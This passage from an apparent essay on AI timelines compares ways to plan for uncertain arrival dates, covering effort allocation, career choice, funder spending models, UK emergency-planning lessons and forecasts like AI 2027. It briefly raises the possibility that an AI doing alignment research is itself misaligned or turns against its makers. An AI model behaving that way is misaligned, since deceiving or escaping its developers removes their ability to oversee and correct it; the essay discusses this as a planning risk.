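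| Units on early arrival | Value of one more unit, early | Value of one more unit, late | Better use of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 / 5 = 0.040 | 0.8 / 95 = 0.0084 | Early, by about 4.8 times |
| 20 | 0.2 / 20 = 0.010 | 0.8 / 80 = 0.010 | Equal |
| 40 | 0.2 / 40 = 0.005 | 0.8 / 60 = 0.0133 | Late, by about 2.7 times |

The advice to work on early arrival therefore applies to the next unit of effort, and it stops being good advice once enough people have followed it. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, extra work on the early problem was 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on the late one because the early problem was going to receive only a tenth as much work. On the same estimates, extra work on either problem would be equally valuable if the early one received about a third as much work as the late one (0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33). So the 2015 paper is not a reason for everyone to prepare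 for early arrival.

The rule can also distinguish a hedge from a bet. If success in the early scenario would be worth 1.5 times as much for the same proportional increase in effort, the shares become 0.3 (0.2 × 1.5) to 0.8, and early arrival should get 27% of the total, which is a hedge. A field that gives AI a 20% chance of coming early but devotes 60% of its effort to that case needs a reason to believe the multiplier is 6. If the field put the chance at 75%, 60% would be too little.

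The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. If success rises with the square root of effort, as it may in a young field, the effort spent on each scenario should be proportional to the square of its probability. If early arrival has a 20% chance, preparing for it should then get only about 6% of the effort, so the first row of the table would be nearly right. If returns didn't diminish at all, the whole field should prepare for the likelier scenario.

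T also has to include future work. Suppose the field has 100 units to spend now, and another 400 will go to the late scenario in the 2030s if AI hasn't come by then. The late scenario can receive up to 500 units, and 20% of 500 is 100, so all of today's direct work should go to early arrival, even though early arrival has only a 20% chance. The field's total effort would then be in exactly the right proportion, but it would look like a bet on early arrival to anyone who counted only the people working on each date today.

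This weakens Ord's worry but doesn't remove it, because someone has to train the people who will do those 400 units. At the balance point in this example, a unit of direct work is worth 0.002 in either scenario. If a unit of teaching today produces 10 extra units of work in the 2030s, that teaching is worth 0.02. The field should therefore keep some people on slow projects that expand its later workforce, and postpone most other late work. Delaney suggests analysing how much of the field's effort goes towards each date. This would help show whether Ord is right, if the analysis separated these two kinds of late work.

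A well-divided field also strengthens the case for research that is useful on any date, which can be a good choice even if it is much weaker than the best specialised work for each date. When 100 units are divided correctly, an extra specialist adds 0.01 in either scenario, after weighting by probability. A generalist who is g times as productive as a specialist in both scenarios adds 2 × g × 0.01, which is more whenever g is above one half. In the calculation at the start of this section, the generalist had to be 80% as good, because that calculation ignored how much work each scenario was already getting.

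### Choosing a date for one person

Ryan Kidd offers a procedure for people starting out in the field in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* ("argmax" is mathematical shorthand for the option that scores highest). He had noticed newcomers becoming convinced that AI would come soon and dropping everything for projects they weren't yet skilled enough to help with. He asks them to

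1. write down how likely they think AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042;
2. write down what they would do if they were certain of each date;
3. estimate how much each of those three plans would reduce the risk of catastrophe;
4. multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest result.

The dates are only defaults. One commenter, who expected AGI within five years, thought these defaults would mislead people, and the reply was that anyone could choose other dates.

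Taken literally, the procedure scores each plan only on the date it was made for, which can lead to the wrong choice. The table shows invented figures for a student who, at the end of 2026, gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 40% in 2032 and 30% in 2042.

| Plan | Impact if 2028 | Impact if 2032 | Impact if 2042 | Score on its own date | Score on all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start safety research now | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
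| Two years of engineering, then research | 0 | 6 | 5 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Doctorate | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

The doctorate scores highest for its own date but lowest when the student counts all three. Kidd partly allows for this. The "~" in his title means "approximately", and he suggests blending the plans, since some projects ready to start now would also be good training for later research. He also says people who dislike risk might prefer a plan that achieves something on every date. In this example, starting research now does that and gives up only 0.2 points.

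Plans can also change, as one commenter pointed out. The student could start research now and begin the doctorate in 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived. If that is worth 3, 1 and 9 on the three dates, it scores 0.9 + 0.4 + 2.7 = 4.0, which beats every fixed plan in the table. Another commenter added that some plans teach a person more than others about when AGI will come and about their own strengths. Revisiting a plan every year doesn't help much without new evidence.

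Several commenters thought newcomers would underestimate what they could do soon. Some people had made useful contributions within their first year, although most already had a background in machine learning. Another commenter often heard aspiring researchers say that they would have almost no impact if AGI came soon, and suspected that they hadn't considered policy work or public outreach. The same commenter doubted that anyone could work wholeheartedly on a plan whose expected impact was only slightly higher than the alternative's. For example, someone might have 8 times as much impact if AGI came late but think it 7 times as likely to come early. Planning for late AGI would then have the higher expected impact, by 8 to 7, but that person would spend every day preparing for something they didn't expect.

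One researcher in the discussion used a different rule, from the mathematics of choosing between options that appear one after another. Under this rule, a person explores for about 37% of the available time and then commits. With 15 years until the researcher's median date for dangerous AGI, that meant five or six years of exploring. But counting four earlier years as a software engineer left only about three years, and counting a computer science degree as well left less than one. A rule whose answer depends this much on the starting point isn't much use, and this one also treats the median as a known deadline.

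Kidd asks what would happen if everyone followed his procedure. If they had similar skills and forecasts, and ignored each other, they would all pick the same date. His third step fixes this as long as people estimate their marginal impact, meaning the difference one more person would make given what others are already doing. A student who would be the tenth person in the world working on early arrival should give that plan a higher score than one who would be the ten-thousandth.

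In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2022) argued for choosing one target date. If AGI came before 2030, Campos estimated, an organisation already trying to build it would probably be the one to succeed (85%), and national policy would probably not do much good in time (70%). If it came later, more companies would be competing (90%), probably along with some governments (80%). Campos therefore recommended working with AI companies and senior researchers to prepare for early AGI, and growing the field, including in China, to prepare for later AGI.

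The dates also affected how selective to be about founders. A funder who wants a crucial organisation to exist might find founders who are good but not ideal. Campos would usually wait a couple of years for better ones if AGI were coming after 2030, but if it were coming before then, the wait could use up much of the time in which the organisation would be useful.

A critic replied that it was almost indefensible to have "a timeline" instead of a probability distribution. The critic argued that moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, so it shouldn't transform anyone's strategy. They were especially worried about gambles that look good only to people who are overconfident about the date. Campos agreed that funders should use the whole distribution, but thought that individuals and even some organisations would find this too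 demanding and need a simpler goal, such as solving their part of the problem by a particular year.

Both points can be right. A person needs a deadline, and can use the newsvendor rule to derive one from the whole distribution. The danger is in planning as if nothing after the deadline matters. Someone who plans to finish by 2030 can still avoid damaging relationships they would need in 2035.

### Assuming today's world

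A planner who has chosen a date still has to imagine the world in which AI arrives. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, proposed assuming that that world will be much like the present one. He called this "nearcasting", after the "nowcasts" that estimate who would win an election if it were held today. People can discuss what a company should do if it is going to build transformative AI next year, but they can say little about how to prepare for AI that arrives at some unknown time in the next several decades.

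In Karnofsky's nearcast, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can build such AI within about a year. It trains its models by having people approve or disapprove of their work on many kinds of tasks, and it can't see much of what happens inside the models. It is far enough ahead, or its rivals are cautious enough, that it can delay a release by 6 to 24 months for safety. These details let Karnofsky ask practical questions, such as which tests Magma should run during the delay.

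He argued that a nearcast gives people a starting point they can adjust for later dates, and that it describes the scenario in which they will have the least time to think once events begin. He added that people can repeat the exercise every few years and see how their conclusions change. He expected each attempt to look silly in some respects afterwards. He also acknowledged that if a nearcast describes a world that is still ordinary a year before transformative AI, that world must then change extremely fast, probably faster than the real one will.

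One reader thought the name "nearcast" gave the method undeserved credibility. People trust nowcasts of elections and weather because forecasters can check them against results, but nobody can do the same for a nearcast of AI until it is too late. Parts of a nearcast can still become visibly outdated. Karnofsky assumed training by human approval, but according to Wiblin's summary, reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers have since transformed mathematics and coding. This supports Karnofsky's advice to repeat the exercise.

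Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a similar assumption in *What’s the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025. He imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow any safety plan he gave it that caused a delay of no more than three months. He wanted to have the best possible plan ready, and thought the existing suggestions fell far short.

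Hobbhahn's own median was that an AI able to replace a top researcher at a leading company would exist in 2027. But he didn't need readers to share that forecast. He asked only that they consider it plausible, with a chance of more than about 10%, and argued that this was enough to require a plan. This is the mayor's reasoning about the volcano, and it was sound whatever happened later. (By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors also expected a similar milestone in 2027.)

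He then made cautious assumptions about everything that might help. He assumed that safety research would improve existing tools but produce no major breakthroughs, and that AGI would come from the same basic kind of model, trained in much the same way. Governments might make some voluntary promises compulsory, but they wouldn't sign a major treaty, and the companies would keep racing. A plan that works under these conditions doesn't depend on good luck. The assumptions suit an emergency plan for two or three years ahead, but they would be a poor guide for someone preparing for 2040, because they rule out political changes that the extra time makes possible.

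Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) criticises picturing AGI in an otherwise normal world, because earlier AI systems may already have changed it. The article describes three scenarios. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents speed up business and research for some time beforehand, making some people very rich and many others redundant. In the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and cooperate.

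The best preparations depend on the path. If the explosion is silent, today's institutions will still be in charge, so it makes sense to prepare them to automate safety research or to slow development down together. If the economy changes first, AI will be a much bigger political issue and quite different people may be in power. If AI first improves how people reason and cooperate, agreements that look impossible today may become realistic, and planners should start preparing for them.

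Lizka Vaintrob, who co-wrote the article, called the usual assumption "present reality + AGI" in a forum post. She warned that if this assumption is wrong, most preparation for advanced AI could be nearly worthless. People might be unprepared for enormous public demand for action, or for governments that can't cope.

The Forethought authors also give the best case for assuming that AGI will arrive in a world like today's. AGI might come so quickly that earlier systems have no time to change much. Extra work might also matter most on this silent path, since few others would be preparing and the setting would be fairly predictable. They find neither argument very convincing. Today's systems already seem close to being able to transform parts of society, and technology rarely advances in a single huge jump. They also doubt that safety researchers are in practice well placed to help on the silent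 path. They don't think focusing on it is clearly wrong, but they suspect it gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture.

The article, which Cotton-Barratt co-wrote, extends his 2015 argument about neglected problems. Only people alive before the first big change can prepare for it, whereas later changes will have more people, and perhaps huge numbers of AI systems, working on them. The reasoning that favoured preparing for early AGI therefore also gives some support to preparing for whatever comes before AGI. People may be able to change the order of these changes, for instance by speeding up tools that help governments cooperate. A reader pointed out that this could go badly if an authoritarian government got the best of those tools first and used them to make its power permanent.

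The criticism is strongest against nearcasts that people use for distant dates. A plan for 2028 can reasonably assume today's companies and laws, though even two years of rapid AI progress could change public opinion. Planners who name the same companies in a plan for 2035 are guessing. A field that prepares for several dates should therefore also prepare for several kinds of world, and it can't do that with nearcasting alone.

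### Leaving unfinished research to AI

The choice of date would matter less if Nesov is right that AI could continue research that people leave unfinished. But the discussion under *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* shows that many things would have to go right for AI to do this.

First, somebody has to assign the work to the AI. One participant doubted that outsiders could do this on a useful scale, because AI companies own most of the computing power and would use it for their own research once AI could automate it. Another replied that several companies have plenty of computing power, so outsiders need only one of them to keep selling access. A third thought all of them might stop selling their best models at about the same time, perhaps because of the danger of cyberattacks. Outsiders a few months behind would then be at a severe disadvantage if progress was very fast.

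The AI also has to be trustworthy, and its work has to be right. Several participants pointed out that AI capable of taking over alignment research might itself be misaligned. Others worried that unfinished theory could point it in the wrong direction and entrench a bad idea.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes up a project, a 50% chance that it does the work honestly and well, and that the human contribution then keeps 40% of its original value. If AI arrives early, the project is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6% of its full value. On Ord's forecast, this raises the expected value of a five-year project from 80% to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 81.2%, which would hardly affect anyone's decision. With a 75% chance of AI within five years, the expected value rises from 25% to 29.5%, an increase of almost a fifth. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect AI early, but the figures would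 have to be much more optimistic for early arrival to be irrelevant to them.

It is more useful as advice on how to do long-term research. People who hope that AI will continue their work should explain why it matters clearly enough that a sceptical company might agree to pursue it. They can put off the parts that need a lot of engineering, which AI may soon do cheaply. They should start early on ways of checking results, since these would help whoever finishes the project. They can also collect evidence that takes years to accumulate. One participant gave the example of ageing research, where scientists must follow the same people for a long time, however clever the AI that later studies the data.

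### How fast funders should spend

A funder can prepare for several dates by choosing how much to spend each year and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer tried to find the best spending rate with a 2022 model. Its funding figures and forecasts are out of date, but it shows what the decision depends on.

The model has a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety, estimated at $4 billion. Each year the funder can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. Savings grow by 20% a year at first and later by 8.5%. Both kinds of spending have steeply diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 2^0.3 = 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the budget for influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Influence also loses half its value in about three years, because the companies it was aimed at may fall behind.

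Research and influence together make up "preparedness". If AGI arrives in year t, the chance of success, Q(t), is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that time. The funder chooses a schedule of spending to maximise

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving in year t. The last factor reduces the value of later success by d = 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first. The equations have no neat solution, so Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for the best schedule.

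The best average spending rates for the rest of the 2020s ranged from about 5% to 35% of capital a year, compared with the estimated 3% at most that funders were spending. If the median date for AGI was 2030, the best rate was about 25% when safety was easy and 35% when it was hard. If the median was 2050, the best rate was about 15% when safety was easy and 5% to 9% when it was hard. This reversal makes sense if the benefit of spending follows an S-shaped curve. A funder facing a hard problem gets little benefit until it reaches the steep part of the curve, so it should spend quickly to get there if AGI is near and save if AGI is far away.

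Choosing the right spending rate mattered most when AGI was near. With a median AGI arrival date of 2030 and an easy safety problem, the best spending schedule raised the chance of success by 38% in relative terms, compared with spending a steady 4% a year. With a median of 2050 and a hard safety problem, the gain was under 2%.

In the model, the best plan sometimes suited a different AGI date from the one the funder expected. A funder with a median of 2030 should sometimes save for a late arrival. This was true when success was unlikely at first but would become much likelier once preparation reached a level achievable within a few decades. Other catastrophes also had to be unlikely, and influence had to be either unimportant or slow to rise in price. A funder with a median of 2050 should sometimes spend quickly, as if AGI were near. This was true when research couldn't replace influence,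 and influence either faded fast or was about to become expensive, for example because governments and large companies were starting to compete for it.

Some of the model's other results are less reliable. It allowed for a "fire alarm", a short period in which the funder knows AGI is about to arrive and can spend heavily. Trammell noticed that the value of this spending depended on the units of money. Cook and Corlouer represented poor returns during the alarm by lowering the exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. This works if $100 million is written as 100, since 100^0.3 is 4.0 and 100^0.05 is only 1.3. If it is written in billions, as 0.1, the results are 0.5 and 0.9, so the supposedly worse spending looks better. Cook and Corlouer replied that their main results assumed no spending after an alarm. Trammell also thought the model had other mistakes large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

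Readers also doubted that funders could spend so much without wasting it. The model assumes that there is always another project to fund, slightly worse than the last. But funders may run out of good projects, and a reputation for spending carelessly could do harm. Saving is also risky, but the model assumes that savings grow smoothly. Cook and Corlouer derived their $4 billion from a wider pool of $32 billion, more than half of which was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed about a month after they looked up the figure.

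Trammell's most basic objection was that no funder controls all the money. If the model recommends that the field spend $400 million this year, and other funders are already spending that much, the right amount for one more funder may be nothing. Cook and Corlouer thought that treating the field as one funder was a good enough approximation, since most of the people involved shared a goal.

Funders who share a goal may still have different forecasts, though. Suppose one funder expects AI early and gives $10 million to emergency preparations. Another expects it late, decides that preparations for early arrival now have enough money, and moves $10 million of its own from them to doctoral scholarships. The first funder has in effect paid for the scholarships. To change what the field prepares for, the first funder would have to agree beforehand with the second on how to divide the funding, or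 pay for emergency work that the second would never have supported.

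## When a planning assumption is mistaken for a forecast

Funders who want to agree on how to divide their money have to tell each other which dates they expect and which they are only preparing for. Governments have to make the same distinction clear to the public. Hospitals, councils and companies need to know what to prepare for, but anyone else can read the plans too and may wonder whether the disasters in them are coming. The UK has published a list of such disasters since 2008, and its experience shows how hard it is to keep people from reading a plan as a forecast.

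### The reasonable worst case

The latest list is the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the public version of a classified assessment. The register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the accompanying *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Each entry describes a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible form of the risk after planners exclude highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

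The government department responsible for a risk writes the scenario using data and expert advice, and panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge it. The department also estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. For malicious acts, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, bases this estimate on the attackers' intentions, their abilities and their targets' weaknesses.

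The result goes into one of five bands. The last two columns of the table convert the bands into rough frequencies, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Accidents and natural hazards (five years) | Malicious acts (two years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Less than once in 2,500 years | Less than once in 1,000 years |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Once in 500 to 2,500 years | Once in 200 to 1,000 years |
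| 3 | 1% to 5% | Once in 100 to 500 years | Once in 40 to 200 years |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Once in 18 to 100 years | Once in 7 to 40 years |
| 5 | Over 25% | More than once in 18 years | More than once in 7 years |

The different periods make the scores slightly misleading. An accident with a 10% chance in five years and an attack with a 10% chance in two years both score 4, but the attack has about a 23% chance over five years.

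An entry therefore contains both a planning assumption (the scenario) and a forecast (the score). The 2026 register gives a score of 4 to a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The government is telling hospitals to prepare for something it thinks has at most a 25% chance of happening in the next five years. People can easily miss this if they see only the scenario.

### 65,000 deaths

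In April 2009, a new strain of influenza known as swine flu spread from Mexico and the United States to Britain. On 16 July, England's chief medical officer cited a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths. The UK had recorded 457 deaths by 18 March 2010, according to *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), an independent review of the government's response.

The chief medical officer took care to explain that the figure was for planning, not a prediction. Some journalists reported it that way, but many headlines were alarming, and people got the impression that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. The *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) acknowledged that many people had taken the word "reasonable" to mean "likely", because nobody had told them how unlikely the scenario was. The scenario was less likely than it sounded because planners had combined a pessimistic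 value for each factor.

People had also been expecting a severe pandemic for years. In 2008, when planners were worried about a deadly strain of bird flu, the government had named pandemic influenza the greatest threat to the country. Many people thought "pandemic" meant a very severe disease, though the word only describes how widely a disease has spread.

The public had no other figure to compare with the 65,000. At first, nobody could have given them a good one, because many infected people had no symptoms. Scientists didn't know how many people had caught the virus, so they couldn't work out what share would die. But once the first wave had passed, the government's modellers had enough data to forecast the second wave very accurately. Hine found that the government never used those forecasts in public because it was still concentrating on the planning figures.

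This is the most useful finding in the review because it shows that a disclaimer isn't enough. People wanted to know what would probably happen, and the only number available wasn't an estimate of that. Hine recommended regularly publishing best estimates of the pandemic's spread and death toll. As the estimates changed during the pandemic, the public would see how uncertain the estimates were.

Hine warned that the gap between the official figures and the mild illness people saw around them could have damaged trust in the government, but it doesn't seem to have done so on a large scale in 2009. Surveys found that the public was very satisfied with the amount of information it received, and few doctors or politicians publicly criticised the response.

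Officials had trouble with the planning assumption too. Several people told Hine it had been hard to switch from a plan made for a worse pandemic to a more proportionate response. Staff tested suspected cases in laboratories, traced their contacts and gave them antiviral drugs, and some contributors thought this went on longer than was useful. Hine therefore wanted ministers to choose openly, early in a pandemic, between preparing for the worst case and acting on the most likely outcome while watching events closely and changing course if necessary.

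People can also mistake a planning figure for what the country can cope with. The national plan's worst case was 750,000 extra deaths, and Hine thought it would be unsatisfactory to imply that the authorities could handle many thousands more deaths than they were equipped for.

None of this shows that preparing was a mistake. Britain had stockpiled drugs and arranged to buy up to 132 million doses of vaccine, and Hine judged these preparations good value because vaccination is cheap compared with the lives it can save. One of the two vaccine suppliers refused a clause letting the government end its contract early, so Hine also recommended more flexible contracts. Anyone planning for an unlikely disaster should likewise arrange in advance how to scale the response down.

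### The wrong pandemic

Britain's plans before COVID-19 relied too heavily on one scenario. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first from the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19, concluded that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Britain's official assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 each contained two main scenarios for infectious disease in people. In the 2019 version, one was an influenza pandemic in which half the population (32.8 million people) fell ill and 2.5% of them, or 820,000, died. The other was an outbreak of a new non-influenza disease, with 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. Planners based it on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, which was caused by a coronavirus but never became a pandemic.

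Officials had not planned for a pandemic caused by something other than influenza, and this omission affected what the country built. In the small outbreak, they assumed that basic contact tracing would control the disease. In the influenza pandemic, they treated mass illness as unavoidable and planned to deal with its effects. A nationwide contact-tracing system would have been unnecessary in the first scenario and, on their assumptions, of little use in the second, so it would have looked valuable only in the scenario they left out.

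The official documents said that the scenarios were not predictions. The underlying forecast was reasonable, since experts throughout the Western world considered influenza the greatest danger of this kind, and Hallett says it still is. But planners treated the most likely type of pandemic as if it represented every type. SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that coronaviruses could be dangerous, so Hallett rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen a coronavirus pandemic.

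A briefing prepared for Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018 shows how a planning assumption can be mistaken for a forecast. One sentence gave a 3% chance of a pandemic in any year and 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. A busy minister could easily have read this as a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths. But the 3% came from counting the three influenza pandemics of the 20th century, and the two later ones were far less deadly than the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 2% of the people who fell ill. By the same crude method, the chance of a pandemic as bad as the one in the plan was closer to 1% a year.

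In 2021 the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review its methods. The Academy advised it to write a range of scenarios for each risk, to explore the uncertainty and find out what else it needed to plan for. Several senior scientists told the inquiry they agreed, and Hallett recommended moving away from single worst cases.

The main objection to writing several scenarios was the amount of work. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the unit that produced the assessments, said that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff didn't have the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. Her approach was to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly in an emergency. Officials had discussed the method's weaknesses before she arrived. The *Summary of Responses to the Questions*, which records workshops held in July 2014, lists "tunnel vision" and the lack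 of a most likely scenario among them. But participants valued the method's simplicity and warned that adding scenarios could make it harder to set priorities.

Planners can answer much of this objection by adding a scenario only when it calls for different preparations. They don't need ten influenza scenarios that differ only in the number of deaths, but they did need one for a pandemic that tracing and isolation could slow. The register already follows this rule for flooding, with separate scenarios for the coast, rivers and surface water.

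The Academy also advised the government not to make likelihood the main factor in setting priorities, because likelihood is often hard to estimate. Hallett agreed that unlikely events deserve planning too. This is good advice if it means that a low and doubtful estimate shouldn't rule out planning for a catastrophe, but the government shouldn't ignore likelihood. If two disasters would do equal harm and cost the same to prepare for, but one is 100 times as likely, a government that can afford to prepare for only one should prepare for the likelier one.

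The 2026 register still uses one reasonable worst case for most risks. The government has corrected the pandemic scenario by making it more general, and planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. But six years after COVID-19 arrived, officials are still reviewing the whole method that produced the error, including the use of several scenarios for each risk, and will apply the lessons from 2027 (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). The UK government (2025) had also started work with the Academy on a trial that compares the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios.

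### The reception of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is an illustrative story, told almost month by month, in which a fictional American company automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. It is neither a forecast in the strict sense nor a planning assumption. Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians were later, and Kokotajlo's was 2028. This means they thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of that year.

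The title of "AI 2027" doesn't convey that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, rather than his median, and many people took the scenario as a prediction. When his median moved to about 2030, newspapers that confused the two reported a bigger shift away from 2027 than he had made.

His forecast then moved earlier again, and by November 2026 the whole group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. *AI 2027* places that milestone in August 2027. A reader who dismissed the scenario in January 2026 because its authors seemed to have abandoned it would have had to reconsider later that year.

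In December 2026, the scenario's pace looks much more plausible than it did at the start of the year, though it is too early to say it was right. Many forecasters still expect AGI decades later. An accurate date would not confirm the rest of the story, which includes guesses about espionage, politics and whether the AI turns against its makers. For example, a company could reach full automation in August 2027 and still keep control of its systems.

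People could use the scenario for planning without settling any of this. A security team at an AI company could read it in 2025 and ask what the team would need by 2027. The team would be making a mistake only if it also told its directors that AGI was coming in 2027, or made no plans for 2028.

### When the year passes quietly

Ord warns that people who become associated with a particular year will lose credibility if it passes without incident. How much they should lose depends on the probability they gave.

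Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to have the right view of AI. The forecaster gives a 27% chance that AI will match top experts by the end of 2028, as Kokotajlo did in the distribution that Ord discussed, and the sceptic gives 2%. If this doesn't happen, the forecaster had given the actual result a 73% chance and the sceptic 98%. The listener's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to

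0.73 / (0.73 + 0.98) = 43%.

That is a small loss. But suppose the listener thought the forecaster had said that AI would almost certainly arrive by then, and remembers this as 95%. Confidence then falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.98), or about 5%, and the misunderstanding accounts for almost all of the loss.

Forecasters are responsible for some of the credibility they lose, though. By November 2026, the highest probability anyone in Kokotajlo's group gave to AI beating top experts before 2028 was 65%. If no such AI arrives in time, the same calculation lowers the listener's confidence in that forecaster to about 26%. The outcome of a bold prediction should change a forecaster's credibility more than the outcome of a cautious one.

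At the other extreme, Cotton-Barratt pointed out in 2015 that a sound estimate of 1% will usually look in hindsight as if it should have been 0%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if the event doesn't happen, while a forecast of 0% scores a perfect 0. If the true chance is 1%, the 0% forecast therefore scores better 99 times out of 100, although the 1% forecast has a slightly better average, 0.0099 compared with 0.0100. It would take about 300 independent events, each with a 1% chance, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one happen.

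Nobody can run repeated trials to test a forecast that advanced AI will arrive early. Judging the forecast fairly requires looking at what the forecaster knew at the time and how well they predicted smaller things, such as next year's test scores.

### The median and the convenient date

Some planners make the opposite mistake and treat a forecast as a plan. They ask when AI will arrive, hear "2038" and set their deadline for 2038. Under the newsvendor rule, this implicitly assumes that being late is no worse than being early.

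The rule can also be run backwards to find out what a deadline assumes. If there is a chance q that AI will have arrived by the deadline, the planner is treating a year of lateness as

(1 − q) / q

times as bad as a year of earliness. Suppose a legislator wants safety rules in force by 2050. On the rough figures for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the chance that AGI will have arrived by then is about 40%, so the legislator is treating lateness as 1.5 times as bad. On Kokotajlo's distribution from March 2026, the chance is nearly 90%, which would mean that having the rules too early is almost nine times as bad as having them too late. Few people would defend that. If the legislator still wants 2050, the disagreement with Kokotajlo must be about the forecast.

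Planners may also be tempted to pick whichever credible date is convenient. Serious forecasters now support dates from 2027 to the second half of the century, so planners can find one to support almost any plan. An AI company could use 2027 to persuade investors that it needs money quickly, and 2050 to persuade a regulator that new rules can wait. Each claim would have a respectable source, but the company can't believe both forecasts at once.

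Planners can use different dates for different decisions in good faith, as long as the dates all come from the same probability distribution. But a planner who switches forecasters whenever the decision changes is choosing an answer first and then finding a forecast to support it. An easy way to check a company for this is to ask which single distribution it uses for both its investment plan and its safety plan.

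### Believing one's own plan

People who spend years preparing for an outcome may come to expect it. In related psychology experiments, people who start from a number tend to stay too close to it even when they know it is arbitrary (anchoring), and people who have just imagined an event in detail tend to consider it more likely. The experiments didn't follow professional planners over several years, so they make the worry plausible but don't show how large the effect would be.

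The evidence from British emergency planning is suggestive. Hine found that expectations built up around bird flu "coloured a great deal of thinking" about the 2009 pandemic, but those expectations came from years of warnings about a real virus as well as from the planning figures. Established procedures, more than officials' beliefs, may also have made the response difficult to scale down.

Plans can also make people too confident that they are prepared. Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it, received only interim plans from two public health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

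If people who prepare for AI to arrive early also expect it to, that is weak evidence that preparing shaped their forecasts, since many of them chose the work because they already had that forecast. Kokotajlo's case is modest evidence against a strong effect. He helped write a detailed story about 2027 and became famous for it, yet within a year he had moved his median later. He also published his probabilities separately from the story and revised them regularly, which may have helped. Planners could protect their own judgement in a similar way by writing down their forecast before they choose a plan and asking someone outside the project to review it.

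### Saying all three things

A planner can prevent much of this confusion by stating the forecast, the planning assumption and the reason for the gap separately. Imagine a government office that is writing an emergency plan in case people lose control of an advanced AI system. It accepts Ord's distribution and thinks that a year without a plan would be nine times as harmful as a year of having one too soon. It could publish this:

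1. *Forecast.* We think there is a 10% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2029, a 50% chance by 2038 and a 90% chance by about 2126.
2. *Planning assumption.* Our emergency plan must be ready by 2029.
3. *Reason for the gap.* AI will probably arrive after 2029. But if it comes sooner, we can't write and rehearse the plan in time, and each year without one would do about nine times as much harm as each year of keeping one ready unnecessarily.

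A critic can now say which part is wrong. Someone who expects AI much later would challenge the first statement. Someone who thinks the plan will be out of date within two years and will cost more to rewrite than the office expects would challenge the third. If that critic persuaded the office that being late is only four times as bad as being early, the deadline would move to 2031 without anyone changing their mind about AI. If nothing happens by the end of 2029, anyone can check that the office had given this a 90% chance.

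The statement doesn't make the office's judgements correct. Ord's distribution could be badly wrong, and the figure of nine is a guess. The office should also test the plan against more than one kind of emergency, so it doesn't repeat the mistake made with influenza.

Whenever the office announces the plan, it can put its forecast of 2038 in the same sentence as the planning assumption of 2029. Newspapers may still print only "2029", as many printed only "65,000" in 2009, but in 2009 they had no official forecast to print instead.
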